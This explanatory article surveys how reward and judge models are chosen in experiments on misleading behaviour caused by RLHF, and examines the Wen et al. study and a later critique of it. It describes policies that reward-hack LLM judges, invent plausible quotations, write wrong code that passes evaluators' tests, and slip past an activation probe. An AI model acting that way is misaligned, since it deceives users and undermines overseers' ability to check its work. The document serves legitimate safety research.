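# Choosing Reward and Judge Models in Experiments on Misbehaviour Caused by RLHF

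## What do reward and judge models do in these experiments?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can put into a formula, such as helpfulness or clarity. Training involves far more outputs than people could read, so an automatic scorer replaces human judges for most of the process. A growing set of experiments examines what the language model learns from the scorer's mistakes, particularly whether it learns to write wrong answers that people take for right ones.

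The policy is the language model being trained, and the training judge is whatever supplies its reward. The judge may be a reward model (a model trained on preferences or ratings to give outputs a numerical score), an LLM judge (a language model instructed to grade outputs) or an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests.

### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes a three-step recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a model on questions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Labellers then compare outputs for the same prompt and mark which is better, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement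 learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. If it gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers A is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all pairs of chosen and rejected outputs. This formula doesn't measure correctness, so if labellers tend to pick the more confident of two answers, confidence will raise the score whether or not the answer is right.

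In the final step, the policy commonly gets one score for a whole answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that every token before the last then gets a reward of zero, which makes it hard to tell which part of the answer deserved the score. The algorithm converts the score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than expected. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This can reinforce false arguments even if the policy has no intention to deceive. If a sampled answer happens to contain a false but well-written argument and the judge scores it highly, the update makes similar arguments more common, and later batches contain more of them for the judge to reward.

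Most of these experiments use one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) estimates expected reward with a second network, the value model, which is trained alongside the policy to predict the remaining reward at each token. PPO also computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Pushing this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1 does not improve PPO's objective, which limits how much a single batch can change the policy.

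Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A reward therefore matters only relative to the others in its group. Suppose a judge scores eight answers as 1 or 0. If it accepts one, that answer's advantage is about 2.5. If it accepts six, each of the six gets a little over 0.5. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns almost nothing from the group, however many of the answers were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states explicitly. A flawed judge therefore does little harm under GRPO if it is equally generous to every answer, but if it accepts only one of the eight and that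 answer is wrong, training strongly reinforces it.

Both algorithms usually come with a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, most often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the judge's score minus β times this divergence, where the developer sets β. PPO implementations traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it directly into the training loss. Developers use the penalty because a reward model is trained on only a finite set of texts. As the policy changes, its outputs resemble those texts less, and Pan and colleagues note that the reward model must then extrapolate. A small β lets the policy move further from the texts the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, while Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which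 Loopholes Get Found?*, trained policies against LLM judges with no KL penalty.

### True reward, human approval and proxy reward

Experiments on misleading behaviour need separate measures of whether an answer is correct, whether it convinces people and whether it scores highly in training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) supplies notation for all three. The true reward, R*, is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes experts with unlimited time, which is too expensive for training at scale, so developers settle for human approval, R_human. This records whether a human evaluator, usually one person with limited time, accepts the output. Even R_human is too expensive to collect at every training step, so developers train on a proxy reward, R_train, which is the score from the training judge.

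The table below uses invented numbers to show how the three can part. Each row describes 100 answers to the same set of questions.

| Policy | Correct (R*) | People accept (R_human) | Training judge accepts (R_train) | Wrong answers that people accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 55 | 55 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| After training: it has improved | 80 | 70 | 85 | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| After training: it fools only the training judge | 50 | 55 | 85 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
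| After training: it also fools people | 50 | 70 | 85 | 30 of 50 (60%) |

The proxy reward rises from 55 to 85 in all three outcomes, so the training curve alone does not distinguish them. Human approval identifies the policy that fools only the judge, since people accept no more of its answers than before. But people accept 70 answers both when the policy really improves and when it misleads them. Only the true reward and the false-positive rate in the last column distinguish these two cases. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as correct.

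Reward hacking means that training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls, as in both of the last two rows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), reports a stricter formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which the true reward must decrease. Neither row would meet that definition, since correctness stays at 50. The looser definition suits these experiments better, because the people who run them worry about policies whose approval rises while their correctness stays the same.

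Reward hacking often sets in late, because a higher proxy reward tends to go with better answers early in training and the two diverge as optimisation continues. Lambert reproduces a 2022 result in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second model's. Comparing the two scores can reveal accidental errors in the first model, but not misjudgements that the labellers made consistently, because both halves of the data would contain them.

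Such shared misjudgements explain how a policy could learn to mislead people even though it receives only R_train during training and never sees R_human. Behaviour that raises R_train often fails to raise R_human. For example, Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarisation model that scored highly on an automatic measure of word overlap but wrote barely readable summaries, which a person can easily reject. But a reward model trained on human choices may also have learned human weaknesses. If people are swayed by rhetoric, the reward model may score rhetoric highly, and a policy that becomes more rhetorical to raise its score will then sway people too. Wen and colleagues use the term U-Sophistry for misleading behaviour that arises in this way without any developer intending it.

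### Hard-to-verify tasks and the hidden answer key

For some tasks, a short program can compute the true reward by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against a thorough set of tests. No such program exists for a summary of a long report, a legal argument or a research plan, and an expert may need hours to judge one properly. These are hard-to-verify tasks, meaning that the available judge cannot check the output reliably without much time or expense. To train on them, developers need a judge that can process text, which in practice means a learned reward model or a prompted LLM judge. A typical LLM-judge prompt contains instructions on what to value, the user's question and two answers, and the model must end with a verdict for one answer or a tie.

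An experimenter who studies such a task directly has the same problem as the developer. Without R*, two columns of the table are blank, and the experimenter can't tell an improved policy from a misleading one. The standard solution is to pick a task that has an answer key and withhold the key from the training judge. The judge scores answers using whatever other information it has, and the policy trains on those scores. The experimenter uses the key only to measure the result.

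Wen and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions about long passages and with programming problems. They asked people to evaluate answers under a time limit, without telling them which came from the policy before RLHF and which from the policy after it. No evaluator saw the same question twice. Using the answer key, the researchers could report how often the answers were correct, how often people approved them, how often people misjudged them (R_human ≠ R*), and the human false-positive rate, the probability that R_human = 1 given that R* = 0. (The formulas printed in the paper have R_train where the surrounding text plainly means human judgements.) They computed the false-positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise the rate could have changed just because the trained policy failed on different questions, where errors were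 easier or harder to spot.

If RLHF makes a policy more misleading, approval should rise more than correctness, and the error rate and false-positive rate should increase. Approval and correctness would rise together if the policy had simply improved.

The design assumes that a policy behaves on a task with a hidden key much as it would on a task with no key. Nobody can check this directly. The design also assumes that the key captures what matters. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, an answer consists of a choice and an argument for it, but R* depends only on the choice, so a correct choice with fabricated evidence counts as a full success.

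It also matters who can see the answer key. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, a rule-based checker hidden from the policy measures correctness and gives no reward, which resembles the design above. However, their judges compare the policy's answer with a reference answer, so the mistakes studied are failures to match the two, such as accepting a lone bracket as correct. A judge without the key can make a different kind of mistake, accepting a wrong answer because it lacks the right one.

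### The judge as an experimental variable

A policy can only learn to exploit errors that its own training judge makes, so a finding that "RLHF teaches models to mislead" is always about RLHF with a particular judge. A different judge might have produced a different finding, so it is not enough to choose a respectable one and name it in the methods section. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that reward modelling is "not merely an implementation detail", since it shapes what a model learns and whether anyone can trust its outputs.

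In a follow-up on 160 of their 250 questions, Wen and colleagues replaced the proxy with R* as the training reward. Correctness went up, and the human false-positive rate rose much less than under the proxy. The subset is small, but the comparison is direct evidence that the misleading behaviour comes from the source of the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Lyu and colleagues held the policy fixed more strictly. They trained the same three starting policies on hard maths problems, once against each of two judges: a small verifier model and the base model from which the verifier was derived. The policies learned to exploit the verifier in all three runs and the base model in one of three. The verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), so an experimenter choosing by accuracy would have picked the judge that proved easier to exploit.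 Three runs per judge are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that swapping the judge can change whether misbehaviour appears.

The type of judge can also matter. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu et al., 2026) compared judges that reason before they grade with judges that do not. Training against the non-reasoning judges easily led to reward hacking, while training against reasoning judges could produce policies that scored well with gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that served as the reference judge in place of an answer key. Errors by that model would therefore go unnoticed.

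Changing the judge is informative only if little else changes with it. Pan and colleagues warn that the choice of algorithm, the data and the way the policy samples its answers all confound the effect of a reward function. A run in which nothing goes wrong is also hard to interpret. The policy may have had no tendency to mislead, the judge may have had few errors that the policy could find, or a strong KL penalty may have stopped the policy before it found one.

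## Which reward signals can an experimenter choose, and what does each trade away?

An experimenter can take the reward from people's recorded choices, from a program, from another language model, or from users directly. The errors in the reward differ by source, and the experimenter knows more about some of them than others.

### Judges that imitate people

Wen and colleagues built three training judges for one study. For the reading task, they trained a general reward model on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. The judge is cheap because such data already exist, and results are relevant to ordinary practice because many developers rely on the same kind of data. Its errors come partly from the visitors, who Wen and colleagues say are untrained and anonymous and often spend about a minute on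 each evaluation. They also come from the difference between everyday chat and questions about a long passage. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, warn that reward models of this type may give length and formatting too much weight relative to content. The experimenter can discover such errors only by testing the finished model.

For the same task, Wen and colleagues also trained a task-specific reward model on 8,525 human ratings of answers with supporting arguments, taken from an earlier study of debate. This judge is trained on the right kind of text, but a new task requires new ratings. Its mistakes may also differ from those of the people who measure the outcome. The debate study asked its raters to do their best without a time limit, while the evaluators who later supplied R_human had three minutes.

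No comparable set of ratings existed for programming, so Wen and colleagues wrote a program that imitates a hurried human evaluator. In a pilot study, their evaluators checked each solution with 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward was therefore 1 if a solution passed the two easiest of the problem's roughly 34 tests, and 0 otherwise. A test counted as easier if more of the untrained policy's solutions passed it. This reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness, measured by the full set of tests, did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.49). The reward's correlation was nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts.

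The rule takes almost no compute to run, and the experimenter knows exactly which wrong solutions it accepts, namely those that pass two particular tests but fail another. The drawback is that a developer with 34 tests would be unlikely to use only two. Ordinary coding rewards have a similar flaw, though, because their unit tests are always incomplete, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

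### LLM judges and rubrics

An off-the-shelf LLM judge needs only a prompt. Pan and colleagues list two of its known weaknesses: it tends to favour its own outputs (self-preference bias) and to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt (position bias). Other errors depend on training data that the experimenter usually can't inspect. An LLM judge also takes more compute to run than a model that only outputs a number. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that judges that write out critiques usually respond more slowly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the judges that reasoned before grading needed four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as were needed to train the policy.

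The same study used judges that imitate a stronger one. The stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave about 164,000 examples scores from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its judgements. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, this training raised the agreement between the 14-billion-parameter model without reasoning and gpt-oss-120b from 42 to 88. An experimenter can measure how far the small judge departs from the stronger model on any output by having the stronger model score it too. However, the small judge also inherits the stronger model's undetected mistakes.

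With a rubric, someone writes a list of weighted criteria, and a grader, usually an LLM, checks the output against each one. Errors can come from a missing or vague criterion, or from a grader that misapplies a good one. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) similarly separates several kinds of rubric fault from failures with other causes. A rubric lets the experimenter read what the judge is supposed to reward, but it doesn't guarantee a robust judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 42 to 61 and the trained one's from 88 to 90, yet policies still learned to hack the rubric-aided judge.

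### Injected flaws and users

The experimenter can also deliberately build a flaw into a judge, for example by adding points whenever an answer contains a certain phrase. CHERRL, a test environment from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds known biases to rubric-based rewards so that researchers can pinpoint the training step at which hacking begins. Wen and colleagues use the term I-Sophistry for misleading behaviour that researchers induce on purpose, and they doubt that findings about it carry over to unintended behaviour.

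Finally, the reward can come from users. Asking people during training is rarely affordable. Wen and colleagues paid at least $1.50 for each judgement in the reading task. At that rate, grading a batch of 1,024 answers costs about $1,500, and a run of 1,200 batches costs about $1.8 million. Experimenters can instead train a reward model on existing user feedback. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study that did this with votes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and got a policy that wrote longer and worse answers. Experimenters can also have a language model play the user, which is cheap but adds simulation errors.

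| Training judge | Where its errors come from | What the experimenter knows about them | Cost | What a result could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | Chat users' tastes and haste; unfamiliar tasks | Little, until they test the model | Low, if the data are public | A common kind of reward can cause misbehaviour on this task |
| Task-specific reward model | Raters' mistakes; small datasets | Some, if they compare the ratings with an answer key | New ratings for each task | Imitating these raters can cause misbehaviour |
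| Program that imitates a hurried human | The shortcut it copies | Everything | Almost none | A policy exploits this shortcut, and the exploit does or doesn't work on people |
| Off-the-shelf LLM judge | Its training and its prompt | Little, apart from well-documented biases | High computing cost | A policy can exploit this widely used kind of judge |
| Small judge trained to imitate a stronger one | Imperfect imitation; the stronger model's own errors | All departures from the stronger model, but not its own errors | Labelling, fine-tuning and computing | One judge is easier to exploit than another, by the stronger model's standard |
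| Rubric with a grader | Poor criteria; a grader that misapplies them | What the criteria are, but not how the grader will err | Writing the criteria, plus the grader's computing cost | Policies game particular criteria |
| Judge with an injected flaw | The experimenter, plus the original judge | Everything about the added flaw only | Little more than the original judge | When and how a policy finds a known flaw |
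| Real users | Limited time and knowledge | Little | Very high, unless the feedback already exists | Training on approval itself causes misbehaviour |
| Simulated users | The model that plays the user, and its instructions | The instructions, but not how the model departs from them | Computing only | A policy exploits users of this simulated type |

### Realism and controllability

Realism is how closely the training set-up matches what developers do in practice. Controllability is how well the experimenter knows the judge's flaws and the true answers, and how easily they can vary one thing at a time. Each has several parts, most of which can vary separately, so experiments don't all fit on a single line with chat preferences at the realistic end and injected flaws at the controllable end.

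Realism depends first on whether the flaw is organic, meaning an error that comes from the judge's data or limits, or injected by the experimenter. It also depends on whether the judge is given the passage, tests or reference answer that a developer's judge would have, and on the training recipe, including the algorithm, KL penalty, starting policy and length of training. The two-test program of Wen and colleagues is only partly realistic. They trained against it with ordinary PPO and copied its flaw from real evaluators, but they wrote the flaw by hand.

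Controllability depends on whether the experimenter knows the truth from an answer key, knows the flaw before training starts, and can change a single variable between runs.

The clearest trade-off is between a flaw that arises naturally and one that the experimenter already knows. An experimenter who writes a flaw into a judge knows what it is, but has to search for flaws that come from 38,716 strangers' choices. They can do this by running the judge on many answers to questions with known correct answers and listing its mistakes. This only covers the answers they tried, and training moves the policy towards other answers, where the judge may have flaws they haven't found.

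Elsewhere there is little or no conflict. A hidden answer key doesn't affect training, so the experimenter can know the truth while the judge has only organic flaws. The experimenter can also change one variable and keep the recipe realistic by running it twice with different judges. Wen and colleagues did this when they replaced their proxy with the true reward. Another experiment could give the judge the passage in one run and withhold it in the other.

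The drawback of using an answer key is that it limits the experimenter to tasks where a developer would normally train on the key.

### A reward model that plays the human

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave up human labels altogether to gain control. The researchers wanted to measure how far a policy can pursue a proxy reward before the true reward falls, which would have taken far too many human labels. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against them. They then scored the results with the gold model, which was never used as the reward during optimisation.

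They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the judge picks the one with the highest score, without any training of the policy. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell while the policy continued to pursue the small model's score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

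where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β allows more optimisation before the decline begins. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α barely changed. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers fitted a similar formula to results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

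The design made over-optimisation measurable because the gold model could easily score any checkpoint. The researchers could also vary the size of the reward model while holding the policy and the data fixed, or vary the data alone. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, for instance, the small reward models did hardly better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

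The design defines whatever the gold model prefers as correct, which removes any difference between human approval (R_human) and the truth (R*). The experiment can detect a policy that fools only the training judge, but it would record a policy that also fools the gold model as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

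They also warn that reward models may make the same errors as each other, which could make the synthetic setting a poor guide to training with people. They did not expect their policies to be able to actively manipulate a judge, but that assumption no longer holds, because *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, which adopted their design, found policies that had learned to deceive its gold judge. The design remains useful for comparing training judges, but an experiment on misleading people also needs an answer key and human evaluators.

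### Is benchmark rank a good basis for choice?

An experimenter who wants a ready-made judge will probably consult a leaderboard. Most reward-model benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model gives the best answer the highest score. RewardBench was the first widely used one, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

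*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth tests whether the model scores equally good answers similarly. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-n sampling with 16 answers per prompt. The benchmark is therefore a good guide when the judge only has to select an answer.

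Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to training. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against 17 reward models. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which were built from a different model lineage than the policy (for example, Llama Instruct rather than Tulu), did little to improve it. Results also suffered when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe within their own set-up instead of downloading the model.

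These results are also limited for research on misbehaviour because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each policy. That suits a developer who wants a good model, but reward hacking often appears late in training. Policies trained with two different judges could therefore have equally good best checkpoints and still behave very differently afterwards.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why a judge's accuracy can predict so little about training. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. They define reward variance as the variance of the judge's scores over the answers the policy is likely to give to a prompt. A judge that scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them correctly but change the policy very slowly. Razin and colleagues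 prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong.

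To test this, Razin and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in treating a reward model, here ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several judges. One judge was perfectly accurate because it kept ArmoRM's ranking, but its scores were squeezed closer together. Training against it raised the true reward more slowly than training against less accurate judges whose scores were more spread out. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of judges, including the artificial one, and Razin and colleagues say that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with the gain. They also found that accuracy matters more in long runs, because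 the true reward eventually levels off under an inaccurate judge and may fall.

The choice of algorithm probably matters too. This comparison used RLOO, which in its standard form only subtracts a baseline from each reward. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, so it would largely cancel the effect of shrinking all the scores by the same factor.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the judge, so no single ranking of judges can suit every policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward without a matching rise in true reward. An experimenter who chose it would probably see reward hacking, but a critic could fairly attribute the hacking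 to the poor judge. With a very low-variance judge, the policy may behave well only because it has hardly learned anything.

Judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. Lai and colleagues trained one policy against each of two LLM judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 88.5 and 87.9 on RewardBench 2 and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues attribute this to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons, such as preferring the kinder answer because it has bullet points. On RewardBench 2, 37% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. The explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on one pair of judges, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote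 the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than the RewardBench score. Its 7B reward model led the policy to write longer and longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72B reward model.

A benchmark that resembles the task can predict training results better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. A general multilingual benchmark accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the results, while the study's own cultural-awareness benchmark accounted for more than 60%. Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure by giving more weight to errors that could harm training. An error on an answer the policy almost never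 gives, for example, has little effect. Their measures usually predicted results after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

An experimenter can cite a reasonable benchmark score to answer the objection that the judge was incompetent, but the score can't show that the judge suits a particular policy. An experimenter with an answer key can check this before training by sampling answers from the starting policy and measuring the judge's accuracy and reward variance on them.

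## Did flawed reward models cause the result in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF"?

Flawed judges caused at least part of the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a proxy, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose far less. The dispute is about which flaws mattered and whether an ordinary developer's judge would have them. Wen and colleagues presented the study at ICLR 2025 as evidence about a standard RLHF pipeline. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage being asked about, and that the policy received only the beginning of it. When they supplied the full text and also changed the model and the prompts, the policy became much more accurate, but their experiments do not show how much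 of that change came from the judge.

### Two tasks and three judges

The reading task comes from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question has four options, and three to five people who read without a time limit decided which one is correct. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct option and the wrong option with the most votes, so a random guess is right half the time. The policy has to choose an option and argue for it.

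The programming task comes from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. The policy writes a Python program from a problem description, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for the reading task on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. For the programming task, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference solutions. They then ran PPO on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

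"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes because developers already used those votes to evaluate models such as GPT-4 and Claude. It used the task-specific reward model because that model had been trained on the kind of output the policy would produce. For programming, it used the two-test program because there were too few ratings to train a reward model.

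The two-test program has a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, so it accounts for about 35% of the variation in them. A second evaluator has a correlation of 0.63 and accounts for about 40%. Neither predicts individual verdicts very well.

### How people evaluated the answers

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task through Upwork, a website for freelancers. After a practice round of ten answers each, they kept 35, removing people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the policy argued. For programming, they hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and kept ten, removing some for careless tests and others for submitting what looked like ChatGPT's work.

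Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes to judge the policy's answer, and they could see the question, both options and the full passage. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program on them. All evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Wen and colleagues counted only ratings above 50% as approval, so a 50% rating from an unsure evaluator counted as a rejection. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts than for incorrect ones.

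For each task, Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions partly by whether the policies before and after RLHF answered them correctly. Both policies were right on about 100 questions, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and error rates for an average question. The false-positive rate is based only on the questions both policies got wrong, about 100 per comparison.

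### What changed after training

Human approval rose under all three judges, while correctness hardly improved.

| Training judge | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before and after | Human false-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
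| Two simplest tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The study's headline result is that the false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading, under the task-specific judge, and by 18.3 points for programming. Each rate is based on about 100 questions, so the standard error of each increase is around 7 points if the verdicts are independent. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the increases.

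For the general reward model, Wen and colleagues also report that correctness fell by 1.8 points. These figures are enough to work out where the extra approval went. An evaluator makes an error by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Let w be the change in the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, and r the change in the share that are right and accepted. Then

w + r = 9.4 and w + (−1.8 − r) = 7.4,

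which gives w = 9.3 and r = 0.1. Nearly all the additional approval went to wrong answers. If training had simply made every argument clearer, acceptance of right answers should have risen too.

Assuming that correctness stayed constant, the same calculation for the task-specific judge gives an increase of about 11 points in accepted wrong answers and a decrease of about 5 points in accepted right ones. The evaluators' final error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance, even though they had the passage.

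Wen and colleagues considered whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the effect. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators under the task-specific reward model, for 76% under the general one, and for nine of the ten programmers. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. Evaluators did not put in less effort when judging the trained policy's outputs. Those on the reading task used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

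The evaluators' comments help explain what changed after RLHF. In the reading task, the policy invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the later ones were plausible quotations containing statistics. The trained policy also argued consistently for one option, whereas the starting policy sometimes began by defending A and ended by defending B. In the programming task, the trained policy's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and it avoided the conspicuous errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas the starting policy's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the full APPS tests, compared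 with 58.3% for the starting policy's, yet the evaluator caught only the starting policy's errors.

When Wen and colleagues used R* as the training reward, human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators on the reading task often chose "unsure" because the reward had not encouraged convincing explanations. Those on the programming task became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better.

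A further experiment tested a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to detect bad behaviour. In earlier research, a probe separated good from bad outputs almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger, with an AUROC of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. Even the best version of a similar probe did little better than chance on the policies of Wen and colleagues.

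*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a preregistered study of invented references, still builds on the findings of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. It calls them the closest prior result and uses the probe's failure to interpret a possible null result of its own.

### The missing story text

Chandna and colleagues originally planned to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They first reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, using the original code but no human evaluators. As in the published results, the proxy reward rose while correctness fell slightly.

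They also noticed that their trained policies had learned to give the same letter in about 98% of answers, A in some runs and B in others. Wen and colleagues had not known that the fine-tuned starting policy they released already answered B 88.5% of the time. If the correct answers are evenly divided between A and B, a policy that almost always gives the same letter gets about half the questions right, whatever the passages contain.

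Chandna and colleagues found in the code that, during PPO, both reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's response, but none of the passage. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the passage. They also found that the policy received at most 482 tokens of the passage, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process 4,096 tokens, although even that would not have been enough for an average passage in full.

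A judge that can't see the story must give an argument the same score whether the story supports or contradicts it. An invented quotation therefore earns the same reward as a real one that sounds equally convincing. The judge may still score correct answers slightly higher on average, because general knowledge can make one option more plausible or because correct arguments in its training data had a recognisable style. But training against this judge directly rewards a policy for writing convincing arguments and gives it very little reward for choosing the right option.

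The cut to the policy's own text makes this worse, because even a policy with a strong incentive to be accurate can't find evidence in the nine-tenths of the story it never receives. The original prompt also requires the policy to give its answer before its argument. Once it has written "B", the rest of the response can only defend B. If Wen and colleagues used the same short excerpts for fine-tuning, the policy may have learned to invent quotations at that stage, by imitating arguments that quoted parts of the story missing from its input.

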